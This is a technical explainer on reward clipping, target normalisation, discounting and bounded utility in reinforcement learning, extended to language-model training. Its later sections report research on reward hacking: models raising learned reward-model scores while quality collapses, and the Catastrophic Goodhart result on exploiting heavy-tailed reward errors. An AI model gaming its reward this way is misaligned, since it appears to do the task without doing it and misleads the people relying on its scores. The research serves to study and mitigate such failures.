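| Plan | Real score | Sum of clipped rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Thirty pellets | 300 | 30 |
| Ten pellets and a ghost | 1,700 | 11 |

The agent trained on clipped rewards eats the thirty pellets because it maximises how often it is rewarded, regardless of the size of each reward. Clipping changes nothing in Pong, where every reward is already −1, 0 or 1. In many other Atari games, frequent scoring goes with high scoring, so van Hasselt and colleagues call clipping a good heuristic for Atari that doesn't carry over to other domains.

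Clipping also distorts choices under risk. *Observe and Look Further* (Pohlen, Piot and colleagues, 2018) describes a bowling game with one throw. With clipped rewards, any throw certain to hit at least one pin is optimal. The agent would prefer a sure single pin, worth 1, to a 95 per cent chance of all ten, which is worth 0.95 after clipping and 9.5 before. Clipping also shrinks large losses. Two gains of 1 point and a loss of 1,000 total −998, but +1 after clipping, so the agent would accept the loss to get the two gains.

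With discounting, clipped rewards give the agent a bounded utility, but so do the real scores if the game has a largest single reward. Clipping changes how the agent ranks histories, and it makes the value of points depend on how they are awarded. Before discounting, 1,600 points count as 1 if the game awards them all at once and as 1,600 if it awards them one at a time.

### Normalising targets with Pop-Art

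Van Hasselt and colleagues normalised the targets instead of clipping the rewards. In their method, Pop-Art ("Preserving Outputs Precisely, while Adaptively Rescaling Targets"), the network produces a normalised estimate g. The algorithm converts g into the targets' original units as σ × g + μ, where μ and σ are the running mean and standard deviation of past targets.

When a new target Y arrives, the algorithm moves μ a fraction β of the way towards Y. It updates a running average of the squared targets in the same way, and computes σ from these two averages. The network then learns from the normalised target, (Y − μ)/σ.

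Suppose that μ = 0, σ = 1 and β = 0.0001, and that the first ghost produces a target of 1,600. The mean rises to 0.16 and the scale to about 16.03, so the normalised target is (1,600 − 0.16)/16.03, or about 99.8.

A target of 1.6 million would also come out just below 100. If d is the distance from the old mean to Y, the distance from the new mean is (1 − β)d. The new variance is (1 − β) times the old variance, plus β(1 − β)d². Dividing the distance by the square root of the variance gives a number that can never exceed

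√((1 − β)/β),

whatever Y is. For β = 0.0001 this is just under 100. The limit holds without any assumption about the rewards, because each extreme target enlarges the scale by which the algorithm divides it.

Changing μ and σ alone would change every value estimate, because they convert the network's output g into a value. A state with g = 5 had an estimated value of 5 before the ghost. With the new scale, the same g would convert to 16.03 × 5 + 0.16, or about 80, although the agent has learned nothing new about that state. Pop-Art therefore adjusts the last layer at the same time. It multiplies the weights by σ_old/σ_new and replaces the constant term b with (σ_old × b + μ_old − μ_new)/σ_new. For this state, g becomes (5 − 0.16)/16.03 = 0.30, which converts back to 5. The adjustment preserves every other estimate in the same way.

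Because the conversion multiplies by a positive number and adds a constant, it never changes which action has the highest estimated value. The ceiling of 100 limits what the network receives in one update, but the agent still prefers 1.6 million points to 1,600. Subtracting a mean is safe here, even in tasks that end, because the algorithm adds it back. Van Hasselt and colleagues also prove that, under plain gradient descent, Pop-Art is equivalent to leaving the targets unchanged and dividing the updates to the lower layers by σ², which cancels the quadrupling.

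The first test of Pop-Art was a small regression task. A network learned to convert binary numbers up to 1,023 into decimal, but every thousandth example was 65,535. Plain gradient descent needed a small step size because of these spikes, so it learned slowly between them. Normalisation without the correction to the last layer allowed a step size ten times larger, but the errors on the smaller numbers jumped after each spike. Pop-Art also used the larger step size and avoided the jumps.

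The main experiment tested Double DQN, an improved version of DQN, on all 57 Atari games. For each game, the researchers recorded the typical size of the gradient, which sets the size of the updates. With unclipped rewards and no normalisation, these sizes spanned more than six orders of magnitude across the middle 95 per cent of games. Clipping reduced the range to nearly four orders of magnitude, and Pop-Art without clipping reduced it to less than two (roughly from 1 to 20).

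After 200 million frames of training per game, Pop-Art scored at least as well as clipping on 32 of the 57 games. Its median gain over clipping was 0.4 per cent of the gap between random play and a human tester's score, and its mean gain was 34 per cent, so a few large gains account for most of the average. Scores rose sharply in Gopher and Centipede, and in Frostbite they went from less than half the human level to near the human level. They fell substantially in Video Pinball and Star Gunner. In Ms. Pac-Man, where a ghost can be worth 1,600 points, the clipped agent pursued ghosts no more than pellets, while the Pop-Art agent learned to hunt them.

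In Time Pilot, the agent trained on unclipped rewards did worse than the one trained on clipped rewards. The unclipped agent learned to shoot a mothership quickly, which is worth many points and leads to the next level. The clipped agent ignored the mothership and shot at anything that moved, a safer strategy that scored more over a whole game. Van Hasselt and colleagues partly blame the discount factor, since with γ = 0.99 neither agent gave much weight to rewards beyond the next dozen seconds. Clipping happened to compensate for this short horizon by leading the agent to the safer strategy.

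### Squashing values

Pohlen and colleagues used real rewards and compressed the values with a curve:

h(z) = sign(z) × (√(|z| + 1) − 1) + 0.01z.

The network stores h of the value. To form a target, the algorithm undoes the curve for the next state, multiplies by γ, adds the reward and applies the curve again:

target = h(r + γ × h⁻¹(estimate for the next state)).

Ignoring discounting, the thirty pellets in the maze game have a squashed value of h(300) = 19.3, and the plan with the ghost has a squashed value of h(1,700) = 57.2. Squashing makes both numbers much smaller but keeps them in the same order, because h is an increasing function.

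In a deterministic task, where each action has only one possible result, applying h to the targets doesn't change the best policy. Each target is exactly h of the correct value, and the action with the highest h also has the highest value. Pohlen and colleagues prove this for any strictly increasing h. They also prove it for random tasks if h only multiplies by a positive constant.

When rewards are random, learning from targets transformed by a curve h that compresses large values can make the agent choose the worse action. Suppose lever A pays 100 on heads and 0 on tails, and lever B always pays 40. The expected rewards are 50 and 40, so A is better. But the network learns the average of its transformed targets. For A, the targets are h(100) = 10.05 half the time and h(0) = 0 the other half, which average 5.02. For B, every target is h(40) = 5.80, so the agent chooses B. Applying the inverse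 of h to 5.02 gives 31.6, so the agent values lever A the same as a certain reward of 31.6.

This resembles ordinary risk aversion, but no utility function of total reward can describe it, because the value depends on when the coin lands. Suppose the agent also collects 1,000 points for certain, again without discounting. If it collects them before the toss, its value at the start is h(1,031.6), since the toss alone is worth 31.6. If it collects them after the toss, its value at the start is the average of h(1,100) and h(1,000), which is about h(1,049.6). The chances of each total are the same in both cases, but the toss adds 31.6 points in the first and about 49.6 in the second.

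The function h is not a bound either, because it grows without limit. For values of z above 10,000, the term 0.01z is larger than the square root, so h mostly divides z by 100.

The Atari console has no source of random numbers, which makes its games a favourable case, although a network that sees only the last four frames may be unable to predict what happens next. The agent of Pohlen and colleagues beat an average human on 40 of 42 games. It was also the first deep reinforcement learning agent to finish the first level of Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards can be hundreds of steps apart. These results also depended on demonstrations by an expert player and a larger γ, so they don't measure the contribution of the curve alone. *Pre-training with Non-Expert Human Demonstration for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (De la Cruz, Du and Taylor, 2018) replaced clipping with the same curve in another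 algorithm, A3C, and reported better performance on six games. *Agent57* (2020), whose agent beat the human benchmark on Atari, also uses the curve.

### Symlog and percentiles

DreamerV3, an agent that Danijar Hafner and colleagues introduced in 2023, learns a model of its environment and practises inside it. It uses a stronger curve, the symmetric logarithm:

symlog(z) = sign(z) × ln(|z| + 1).

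| Number | Clipped | h | symlog |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 1 | 2.42 | 2.40 |
| 1,600 | 1 | 55.0 | 7.38 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 10,999 | 13.8 |

Stronger compression distorts choices more if the algorithm averages the compressed values. A fair coin toss for 100 or nothing has an average symlog of 2.31, which converts back to 9.05, so an agent that compared these averages would choose a certain 10 over the toss, even though the toss is worth 50 on average.

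How much the curve distorts the value estimate depends on whether the algorithm averages before or after undoing it. DreamerV3's value network outputs probabilities for a fixed list of possible returns, called bins. For the coin toss, it can put half the probability near 0 and half near 100. If the algorithm averages the squashed positions of the bins and then undoes the curve, the result is 9.05. If it first converts each bin to real units and then averages, the result is 50. Later versions of DreamerV3 convert first, with bins that lie close together near 0 and far apart at large values. This keeps the curve from biasing the estimate, and the network still learns from moderate numbers because its outputs are probabilities.

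For the policy network, DreamerV3 divides returns by the distance between their 5th and 95th percentiles, smoothed over time, and never by less than 1. Suppose 99 returns are spread evenly between 0 and 10 and one is 1,600. Their standard deviation is about 159, so dividing by it would squeeze the ordinary returns into a range of about 0.06. The outlier doesn't affect the percentile distance, which is about 9, so dividing by that leaves the ordinary returns with a range of about 1. Dividing every return by the same number matters only because it changes their weight relative to the entropy bonus. The minimum divisor of 1 keeps the algorithm from magnifying tiny returns that may be mostly noise, and while returns are that small, the bonus keeps the agent exploring.

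*Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks* applies DreamerV3's tricks to PPO, a widely used algorithm that had relied on reward clipping in Atari. It tests them with and without clipping, because clipping removes most of the differences in scale that the tricks are meant to handle.

### Scaling and bounding returns in current practice

SimbaV2 is a network design for controlling simulated robots. *Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) combines it with soft actor-critic, an algorithm that trains a policy network and a value network with an entropy bonus. The value network predicts probabilities over a fixed range of returns, so the algorithm must keep returns inside that range.

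SimbaV2 scales rewards using a running discounted return. (The printed formula multiplies the old total by 1 − γ, presumably a typo for γ.) It divides each reward by the larger of two numbers: the standard deviation of the running return, or the largest running return so far divided by the top of the range. It doesn't subtract a mean, because shifting rewards can change the best policy in tasks that end.

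The second number matters when an agent consistently does well. Suppose the range is −5 to 5 and returns have settled near 100, with a standard deviation of 2. Dividing by the standard deviation would give returns of 50, ten times the top of the range. The bounding rule divides by 100/5 = 20, which brings them to 5.

Lee and colleagues removed each part in turn and trained on 57 tasks. Cartpole-balance (a simulated pole-balancing task) and cartpole-swingup each have a maximum score of 1,000. The other scores are averages relative to a reference level.

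| Version | All 57 tasks | Five MuJoCo tasks | Cartpole-balance | Cartpole-swingup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.892 | 1.617 | 999 | 880 |
| No reward scaling | 0.852 | 1.395 | 999 | 881 |
| No return bounding | 0.868 | 1.620 | 694 | 758 |

The overall differences are small, and with three runs per variant their confidence intervals overlap. The effect of bounding on cartpole-balance is clear, since the interval without it runs only from 659 to 730. Without bounding, the agent failed at this easy task because it performed so consistently that its returns barely varied. By contrast, most of the benefit in MuJoCo, a group of simulated bodies whose rewards vary more, comes from scaling.

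Return bounding increases its divisor whenever the agent gets a record return. This shrinks every reward in the same proportion, so larger returns stay better and the agent's utility doesn't level off. It would level off only if the algorithm clipped values at the end of the range. Disco103, a learning rule found by automated search, does clip them. According to Luo (2026), in *Self-Discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, it compresses each value target with almost the same curve that Pohlen and colleagues used, then clips the result between −300 and 300. The upper limit corresponds to a value of about 59,000, and the network can't distinguish between values above that.

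Luo multiplied the rewards of Catch, a small game in which a paddle catches falling balls, by factors from 0.001 to 1,000. Scores are divided by the same factor, so 1 is perfect play. With rewards 1,000 times larger, A2C, a standard algorithm, scored 0.002 without Pop-Art and 0.996 with it. With very small rewards, Pop-Art helped little and both versions scored near 0. The entropy bonus, which outweighs rewards of 0.001, may explain this.

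Disco103 stayed above 0.8 over the whole range. When Luo reset Disco103's internal memory to zero after every update, it stayed above 0.8 only for factors of 1 or more, so the memory seems to help normalise small rewards. But the reset did not have this effect in a small version of Breakout. This is one researcher's study of small games, so it provides little evidence of how wide the usable range would be in larger tasks.

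Other algorithms normalise returns by subtracting a running mean and dividing by a running standard deviation. In methods that adjust the policy directly, subtracting the same number from every return doesn't change the expected update, because the probabilities of the actions add up to 1. *K-Score* (Xia and Li, 2025) replaces the running statistics with a Kalman filter, which tracks a drifting mean from noisy measurements, and reports faster learning on two simple control tasks.

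Their formulas don't fully solve the problem of scale. The filter divides by its uncertainty about the mean, not by the spread of the returns. With fixed noise settings, that uncertainty doesn't depend on the returns, so rewards 1,000 times larger give normalised returns 1,000 times larger until someone retunes the settings. The adaptive version estimates one of the two settings from the data, which corrects only part of the change in scale, so if rewards grow 10,000-fold, normalised returns still grow about 100-fold.

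### The discount factor as a training setting

Atari researchers train agents with a discount factor, γ, but report undiscounted scores. An agent that acts on every fourth frame makes 15 decisions a second. At γ = 0.99, a reward 12 seconds away has 16 per cent of the weight of an immediate one, and a reward a minute away has about 0.01 per cent. Van Hasselt and colleagues let each test game run for up to 30 minutes, or 27,000 decisions, and counted every point equally. Researchers use γ here to get high scores, not because they think later points are worth less.

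Raising γ to 0.999 gives a reward a minute away 41 per cent of the weight of an immediate one, but it also makes learning less stable. If the next reward is far off, the values of two successive states differ by about 1 per cent at γ = 0.99 and by about 0.1 per cent at γ = 0.999. The network separates such similar states poorly, so an update that raises the value of one state also raises the value of the next. That value is part of the target, so the target rises too, and the values can diverge.

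Pohlen and colleagues reached γ = 0.999 by adding a temporal consistency loss, which penalizes updates that change the estimate for the next state. They say that earlier deep reinforcement learning on Atari used horizons ten times shorter.

When data are scarce, a lower γ can act as a regulariser. Suppose action A gives an immediate reward of 1 and action B gives none. Each then leads to its own endless stream of rewards, 0 or 1 with equal probability, so A is better by exactly 1. After 625 samples of each stream, the estimate of a stream's average reward is typically off by 0.02. If the estimate for B's stream is 0.02 too high and the other is correct, then at γ = 0.99 the error adds 99 × 0.02 = 1.98 to B's value, and the agent wrongly picks B. At γ = 0.9 it adds only 9 × 0.02 = 0.18, and the agent correctly picks A. But if B's stream really were better by 0.02, the lower γ would shrink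 that real advantage in the same way, and the agent would wrongly pick A.

The lower γ works like a penalty that keeps the estimates small. If an algorithm uses 0.9 where the designer's own factor is 0.99, its error for a state is

V(s) − r − 0.9V(s′) = [V(s) − r − 0.99V(s′)] + 0.09V(s′),

where V(s) is the estimate for the state and V(s′) the estimate for the next one. The bracket is the error at γ = 0.99. The extra term pulls the estimate down when the next state's value is positive and up when it is negative, in proportion to its size. *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning* derives an equivalence of this kind for several learning algorithms, and its experiments suggest that the benefit depends strongly on how much data the learner has and how the data were collected.

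An engineer who lowers γ from 0.99 to 0.9 to stabilize learning also cuts the bound on the training objective to a tenth of its value, but still evaluates the agent by its undiscounted return.

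## How are rewards bounded and discounted when language models are trained?

Developers usually give a language model a single reward at the end of each response and don't discount it. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, no response can earn more than 1, however long it is. But developers also train language models on scores from a learned reward model. These scores have no fixed upper limit, and in some experiments training on them has ruined the language model.

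A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the usual formulation, described by Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, each token is an action, and the state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far. An episode is one response, which ends when the model produces an end marker or reaches a maximum length. Choosing a token only adds it to the text, so all the randomness comes from the model's choices.

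The reward can come from a program that compares a mathematical answer with the known solution or runs tests on code. For requests with no checkable answer, developers collect judgements about which of two responses is better. They then train a second network, the reward model, to score the preferred responses higher.

According to Yang and colleagues, nearly all training frameworks set γ = 1. The usual justification is that responses have a limited length, so the return is finite. When the only reward is a correctness check at the end, the return equals that one reward and is finite even without a length limit. The expected return is then the probability of a correct answer, which is what most tests of mathematical ability measure. The training objective therefore matches the test, unlike the discounted objectives used for Atari games.

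### What a discount would do

With γ below 1, a correct answer of T tokens is worth γᵀ, and a wrong answer is worth 0 at any length. Suppose a model can write 500 tokens and be right 80 per cent of the time, or write 5,000 tokens and be right 95 per cent of the time. The longer answer has the higher expected reward only if γ is above about 0.99996.

| γ | 500 tokens, 80% correct | 5,000 tokens, 95% correct |
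|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.99999 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 0.9999 | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| 0.999 | 0.49 | 0.006 |

The longer answer is better only if γ is above about 0.99996. At γ = 0.99, a common value in Atari, even the 500-token answer is worth only 0.005. A ten-token guess that is right 5 per cent of the time is worth 0.045, so the model would do best to guess.

Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, use this effect to shorten responses. If p is the probability of a correct answer and L is the average length of the correct ones, the expected discounted return for γ close to 1 is approximately

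p × (1 − (1 − γ)(L − 1)).

As γ approaches 1, the length term approaches zero, so any difference in accuracy eventually outweighs any difference in length. Ayoub and colleagues prove that a Blackwell-optimal policy in this setting has the highest achievable accuracy and, among the policies with that accuracy, the shortest correct answers on average. They also show that, for a finite set of policies and questions, a single value of γ below 1 is close enough to 1 for this result to hold on every question.

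If the extra 4,500 tokens raised accuracy from 94 to 95 per cent, the longer answer would be better only for γ above about 0.999998. Developers still have to find a suitable γ by experiment.

### Experiments with discounted training

Ayoub and colleagues trained four models with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which samples several responses to the same prompt and rewards each one according to how it compares with the others. A correct answer with K reasoning tokens earned γᴷ. The tokens of the final answer did not count toward K, and rewards for correct formatting were not discounted. When the researchers discounted the whole response, accuracy on school-level problems fell by 0.5 to 1 percentage point, partly because the model sometimes shortened long numbers by dropping zeros.

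They trained the two smaller models on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and MATH, a set of competition problems. They trained the two larger models on another collection and tested them on other benchmarks. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Test | Accuracy, γ = 1 | Accuracy, discounted | Tokens, γ = 1 | Tokens, discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | GSM8K | 91.1% | 91.1% | 218 | 170 |
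| Qwen2.5 7B | MATH | 64.8% | 64.6% | 491 | 385 |
| Llama 3 8B | GSM8K | 80.9% | 81.1% | 125 | 109 |
| Llama 3 8B | MATH | 24.5% | 24.8% | 328 | 258 |
| Phi-4 | AIME 2025 | 14.0% | 19.3% | 1,264 | 800 |
| Phi-4 | OLYMPIAD | 36.9% | 35.7% | 1,060 | 708 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | AIME 2025 | 10.0% | 10.7% | 891 | 700 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | OLYMPIAD | 35.1% | 34.8% | 798 | 684 |

Responses were 13 to 37 per cent shorter in these rows, with little change in accuracy. Phi-4's gain on AIME 2025 looks large because the test has only 30 questions, and it amounts to between one and two more correct answers.

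Accuracy stayed stable partly because of how the researchers chose γ. They reported the discounted run with the shortest responses among those that at least matched the undiscounted run's training accuracy. In a separate test with Qwen3 1.7B, lowering γ reliably shortened responses, but stronger discounting could also reduce accuracy. Ayoub and colleagues warn that if training moves too fast, the model can learn to stop early and lose its ability to reason. They reduce this risk by penalising large changes from a recent copy of the model.

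Rewarding correctness alone can make responses too long. In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025) gave two models a reward of 1 for each correct answer. The responses grew until many exceeded the 16,000-token context window, the most text a model could process at once, and training accuracy fell.

The researchers then trained Llama 3.1 8B with a correctness reward that varied with length and a repetition penalty, each with its own discount factor. A low factor worked well for the repetition penalty because it concentrated the penalty on the repeated tokens. But with a low factor on the correctness reward, the model quickly abandoned approaches that didn't soon lead to a correct answer. It switched approaches more often, which the researchers measured by counting the word "alternatively", and its test performance fell.

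Yeo and colleagues suggest that too few of the tokens before the correct answer received reward, so training undervalued the intermediate steps. They used PPO, which discounts the reward for each token by its distance from the end, so with a low γ the early tokens of a long response receive almost no reward. Ayoub and colleagues instead discount the reward by the length of the whole response, and GRPO gives every token the same credit. Their discount can therefore shorten responses without giving early reasoning less credit than later steps.

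### Catastrophic Goodhart

A learned reward model measures quality imperfectly. Developers usually limit the harm from its errors by subtracting a penalty from the reward when the trained model drifts from the base model, the model as it was before reinforcement learning. The penalty is proportional to the KL divergence, which measures, in nats, how far the trained model's response probabilities differ from the base model's.

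Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this penalty can fail completely if the errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error larger than x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Suppose the base model's responses score above t with probability 1/t³, for any t above 1. The average score is then 1.5. A trained model could behave like the base model except that it scores above 1,000 once in 100 responses, instead of once in a billion. Scores in that range average 1,500, so the overall average rises to about 16.5, and the KL divergence from the base model is 0.15 nats. If the trained model instead scored above 1,000,000 once in 100,000 responses, the average would still be about 16.5, but the divergence would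 be only about 0.0003 nats. Making the high scores rarer and more extreme can therefore raise the average to any level with arbitrarily small divergence.

If the extreme scores come from errors in the reward model, true quality hardly changes despite this gain, provided that true quality is not itself heavy-tailed. In the second case, 99,999 of every 100,000 responses are as good as before, and the other one scores highly only because of such an error.

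The trick doesn't work when scores have light tails. If scores exceeded t with probability e^(−t), for any t above 0, raising the average by 15 would require a divergence of at least 12.2 nats. Kwa and colleagues also prove that when error and quality are light-tailed and independent, and quality has no upper limit, expected quality grows without limit as the penalty weakens.

It matters whether the reward model's errors are independent of response quality, as well as whether they are light-tailed. In one example, quality follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The reward model makes large errors on responses of middling quality (between −1 and 1) and none on the others. The highest scores then go mostly to middling responses that the model overrates, so selecting for those scores brings quality back to the average.

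To test whether real reward models have heavy tails, Kwa and colleagues had Llama 7B-chat write 16,000 short responses and scored them with the reward model Starling 7B-alpha. The scores were approximately normally distributed, which is light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. A model that produced the highest-scoring sequence they found 1 per cent of the time would diverge from the original model by 13.35 nats and gain only about 0.02 in average score. This is good evidence against heavy tails in that reward model, though they couldn't search every possible text and tested only two reward models.

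A finite context window allows only finitely many texts, so every reward model has a highest score. But that score can be so far above ordinary ones that the bound has no practical use.

A low enough bound on each response's score prevents the catastrophe. If scores lie between 0 and 1, a response that appears once in 100,000 times can add at most 0.00001 to the average. Bounding only the average doesn't help. For example, the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), converts any number into one between 0 and 1. It converts the average score of 16.5 into almost exactly 1, so the model that almost never changes its behaviour still earns nearly the highest possible reward.

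Bounding rewards has a drawback if the extreme values are real. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, whose profits are heavy-tailed. If its designer clips the rewards, the agent has no incentive to account for huge gains or losses.

### Bounding a learned score

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, compared several ways of transforming reward-model scores. Reward hacking means raising the score without doing the task better, and RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Their own method, Preference as Reward (PAR), replaces the score r with

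sigmoid(r − r_ref),

where r_ref is the score of a reference response to the same prompt, written by the model before reinforcement learning. By default, PAR averages this quantity over ten reference responses, but one worked about as well.

In reward models of this kind, the sigmoid of the difference between two responses' scores represents the probability that a judge would prefer the first response. PAR's reward is therefore the estimated probability that a judge would prefer the model's response to the reference.

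| Points above the reference | PAR reward |
|---|---|
| −1 | 0.27 |
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.73 |
| 5 | 0.993 |
| 10 | 0.99995 |

Because the sigmoid always rises, the same response to a given prompt still has the highest reward, but the amount of drift a higher score can offset changes. Fu and colleagues set the penalty at 0.005 per nat in their main experiments. Without PAR, going from 5 to 10 points above the reference offsets 5/0.005 = 1,000 nats of drift. With PAR, it offsets only about 1.3 nats, while going from 0 to 1 point still offsets 46.

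It also changes how the model treats risk. An even chance of matching the reference or beating it by 10 points is worth 0.75, the same as beating it by 1.1 points for certain. In a video game, the total can still grow with the number of rewards even if each one is clipped. A language model's response earns only one score, so bounding that score bounds the whole return, apart from the drift penalty.

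The main experiment trained Gemma2-2B, a small language model, with PPO for one pass through the data. DeepSeek-V3, another language model, judged the responses. The table shows the starting model and some of the methods. The win rate is the percentage of comparisons won against the starting model on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark, adjusted for length. MT-Bench scores range from 0 to 10.

| Method | Reward used in training | Win rate | MT-Bench |
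|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | none | 50.0% | 4.56 |
| Vanilla PPO | the raw score | 0.1% | 1.93 |
| Clip | the score, limited to the running mean plus or minus one standard deviation | 0.0% | 1.26 |
| Min-max | the score's position between the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 4.88 |
| PAR | the sigmoid of the score minus the reference score | 70.8% | 5.06 |

With the raw score, the reward kept rising during training while response quality collapsed. Asked for slides on chip design in aerospace, one model trained this way wrote a largely meaningless string of technical terms.

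Clipping failed in the same way because its limits move with the model's scores. If the running mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 1, the limits are -1 and 1, so a score of 1 earns the highest reward. If the mean then rises to 3 as the model learns to score higher, the limits become 2 and 4, and a score of 1 earns the lowest reward. The reward is capped at any given moment, but the score needed to reach the cap rises with the model's scores, so the model can keep gaining by scoring higher. PAR's reference comes from a fixed model, so scoring 1 point above the reference always earns 0.73.

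Min-max also has moving limits, yet it did nearly as well as PAR. One possible reason is that a record score widens the range, which shrinks every other reward relative to the drift penalty. If the range grows from 10 points to 50, a one-point gain in score adds 0.02 to the reward instead of 0.1. In a second pass through the data, min-max's win rate declined while PAR's stayed high.

A more direct test of a fixed bound capped every score at a chosen value, such as 5. Lower caps reduced reward hacking, and so did a stronger drift penalty. WARM addresses reward hacking without a cap by averaging the weights of several reward models, and it reached a win rate of 60.7 per cent.

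Some evidence suggests that very high reward-model scores are unreliable. The reward model's estimated preferences tracked the judge's verdicts up to about 0.8, or 1.4 points above the reference, but less closely beyond that. Because the judge was a language model, two authors rated 200 comparisons by hand in a later experiment. They preferred PAR's responses in 70.0 and 71.5 per cent of cases, compared with 68.5 per cent for GPT-5-nano, the automatic judge in that experiment.

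The bound may also help by stabilizing learning, because very large rewards make the targets of PPO's value network, or critic, hard to fit. Fu and colleagues prove that if every reward has a size below 1, the variance of the return is at most 1/(1 − γ)². They use γ = 0.999 instead of the usual γ = 1, so this limit is a million, which is far too loose to explain much. A tighter limit follows because PAR's reward arrives only at the end and lies between 0 and 1. Leaving the drift penalties aside, the variance is at most 1/4.

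PAR only slightly improved the best model reached at any point in training. Its main benefit was to keep the model good for longer, which gave developers more leeway in when to stop training. It also made little difference for Qwen3-4B, which didn't collapse when trained on raw scores.

### Why the bound matters less under GRPO

PAR had a smaller effect with GRPO. On Llama 3.1 8B, the win rate with raw scores fell from about 68 to 52 per cent as the score kept rising. With PAR it also fell, but only to about 62 per cent. On Qwen3-4B, raw scores did slightly better than PAR (84 against 81 per cent). Fu and colleagues attribute the smaller effect mainly to GRPO's lack of a critic.

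GRPO's rescaling probably contributes too. For each group of responses to a prompt, it subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. In a group of five, no rescaled reward can exceed 2, whatever the raw scores. A response that scores 1,000 while the other four score 1 gets the same training signal as if it had scored 2.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation also undoes much of PAR's levelling-off. Suppose five responses beat the reference by 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 points. Their PAR rewards all lie between 0.993 and 0.9999, so the best and worst differ by less than 0.007. After the division, they differ by 2.7, almost the same as the 2.8 they would differ by with raw scores. Training therefore still strongly pushes the model to raise scores that are already far above the reference, even though the reward itself can never exceed 1.

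## Can a reinforcement learner have a utility that levels off in total reward?

Yes, but in most cases the agent has to keep track of how much reward it has already collected, and standard algorithms don't do this. When economists and philosophers discuss bounded utility, they usually picture a curve that flattens as the total grows. An agent with such a utility maximises the expected value of f(G), where G is its total reward and f is an increasing function with an upper limit. (Discounting also gives a bound, but the bound comes from the time weights, and the agent stays risk-neutral in discounted reward.)

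Suppose f(G) = min(G, 10), so reward beyond 10 adds nothing. The agent has one pull left on a machine with two levers. The safe lever pays 1 for certain, and the risky lever pays 5 or 0 with equal probability.

| Reward so far | Expected utility of the safe lever | Expected utility of the risky lever |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 9 | 10 | 9.5 |

The best action depends on past reward, a feature that philosophers call background dependence. An agent should gamble if it has earned nothing, can pull either lever if it has earned 8, and should not gamble if it has earned 9.

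### Why the standard method fails

Most reinforcement learning algorithms rely on the Bellman equation, which defines the value of each state from the values of the states that can follow it:

V(s) = the highest expected value of r + V(s′) over the available actions.

Here r is the next reward and s′ is the next state. The equation works because total reward splits into r and the reward that comes after it. Past reward adds the same constant to every option, so it can't change which option is best, and the learner needs to store only one value per state.

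With min(G, 10), the total no longer splits in this way. Suppose a coin toss gives the agent 9 or 0 before it reaches the machine. The state "at the machine" is the same after either result, so a policy that depends only on the state must pull the same lever in both cases. Always pulling the risky lever has an expected utility of 6, and always pulling the safe one has 5.5. Pulling the risky lever after a 0 and the safe one after a 9 gives 6.25. AIXI could find this better policy because it chooses actions based on the whole history, including past rewards.

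*Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes* (Marthe, Garivier and Vernade, 2023) proves that dynamic programming can optimise an objective exactly in every undiscounted task with a fixed number of steps only if the objective has two properties. This holds even for algorithms that store the full probability distribution of the future return, an approach known as distributional reinforcement learning. The first property is a version of von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence condition. The second is that adding the same reward to every outcome of two gambles never reverses the agent's preference between them. The capped utility lacks the second property, since adding 9 to both levers reverses the preference.

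Among continuous objectives, only the expected sum and the exponential utilities have both properties. For a smooth f, this is because of how its slope must change. If adding any constant c to the total reward never changes a preference, then f(x + c) and f(x) represent the same preferences, so one is a positive affine transformation of the other. The slope of f at x + c is therefore its slope at x multiplied by a factor that depends only on c. This means the slope is either constant, which makes f a straight line, or exponential, which makes f exponential up to an added constant.

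### The exponential utility

The exponential utility that levels off is

f(G) = 1 − e^(−λG),

where λ is a positive number. It never exceeds 1, and if rewards are never negative it never falls below 0. If losses can grow without limit, however, so can the negative utility.

Suppose the agent has already collected c and the rest of its return will be X. Its expected utility is

1 − e^(−λc) × E[e^(−λX)],

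where E stands for the expected value. The past enters only through the positive factor e^(−λc), which multiplies every option equally. The agent therefore always prefers the option with the smallest E[e^(−λX)], whatever c is.

At λ = 0.1, this quantity is 0.905 for the safe lever and 0.803 for the risky one, so the agent pulls the risky lever whether it has earned 0 or 9. At λ = 1, the figures are 0.368 and 0.503, so it pulls the safe lever in both cases. The agent switches at a λ of about 0.66.

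A gamble's certainty equivalent is the sure amount that the agent finds as good as the gamble. For an exponential utility, it is −ln(E[e^(−λX)])/λ. At λ = 0.1, the certainty equivalent is 2.19 for the risky lever and 3.52 for the coin toss for 9 or 0. For the toss followed by the lever, it is 5.71, the sum of the two. Certainty equivalents add like this when the gambles are independent, which lets a modified Bellman equation work.

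Ronald Howard and James Matheson introduced this approach in 1972, according to *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria* (Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz, 2023). The paper also gives an approximation for small λ, the mean minus λ/2 times the variance. For the risky lever, this is 2.5 − 0.05 × 6.25 ≈ 2.19, which matches the exact value to two decimal places.

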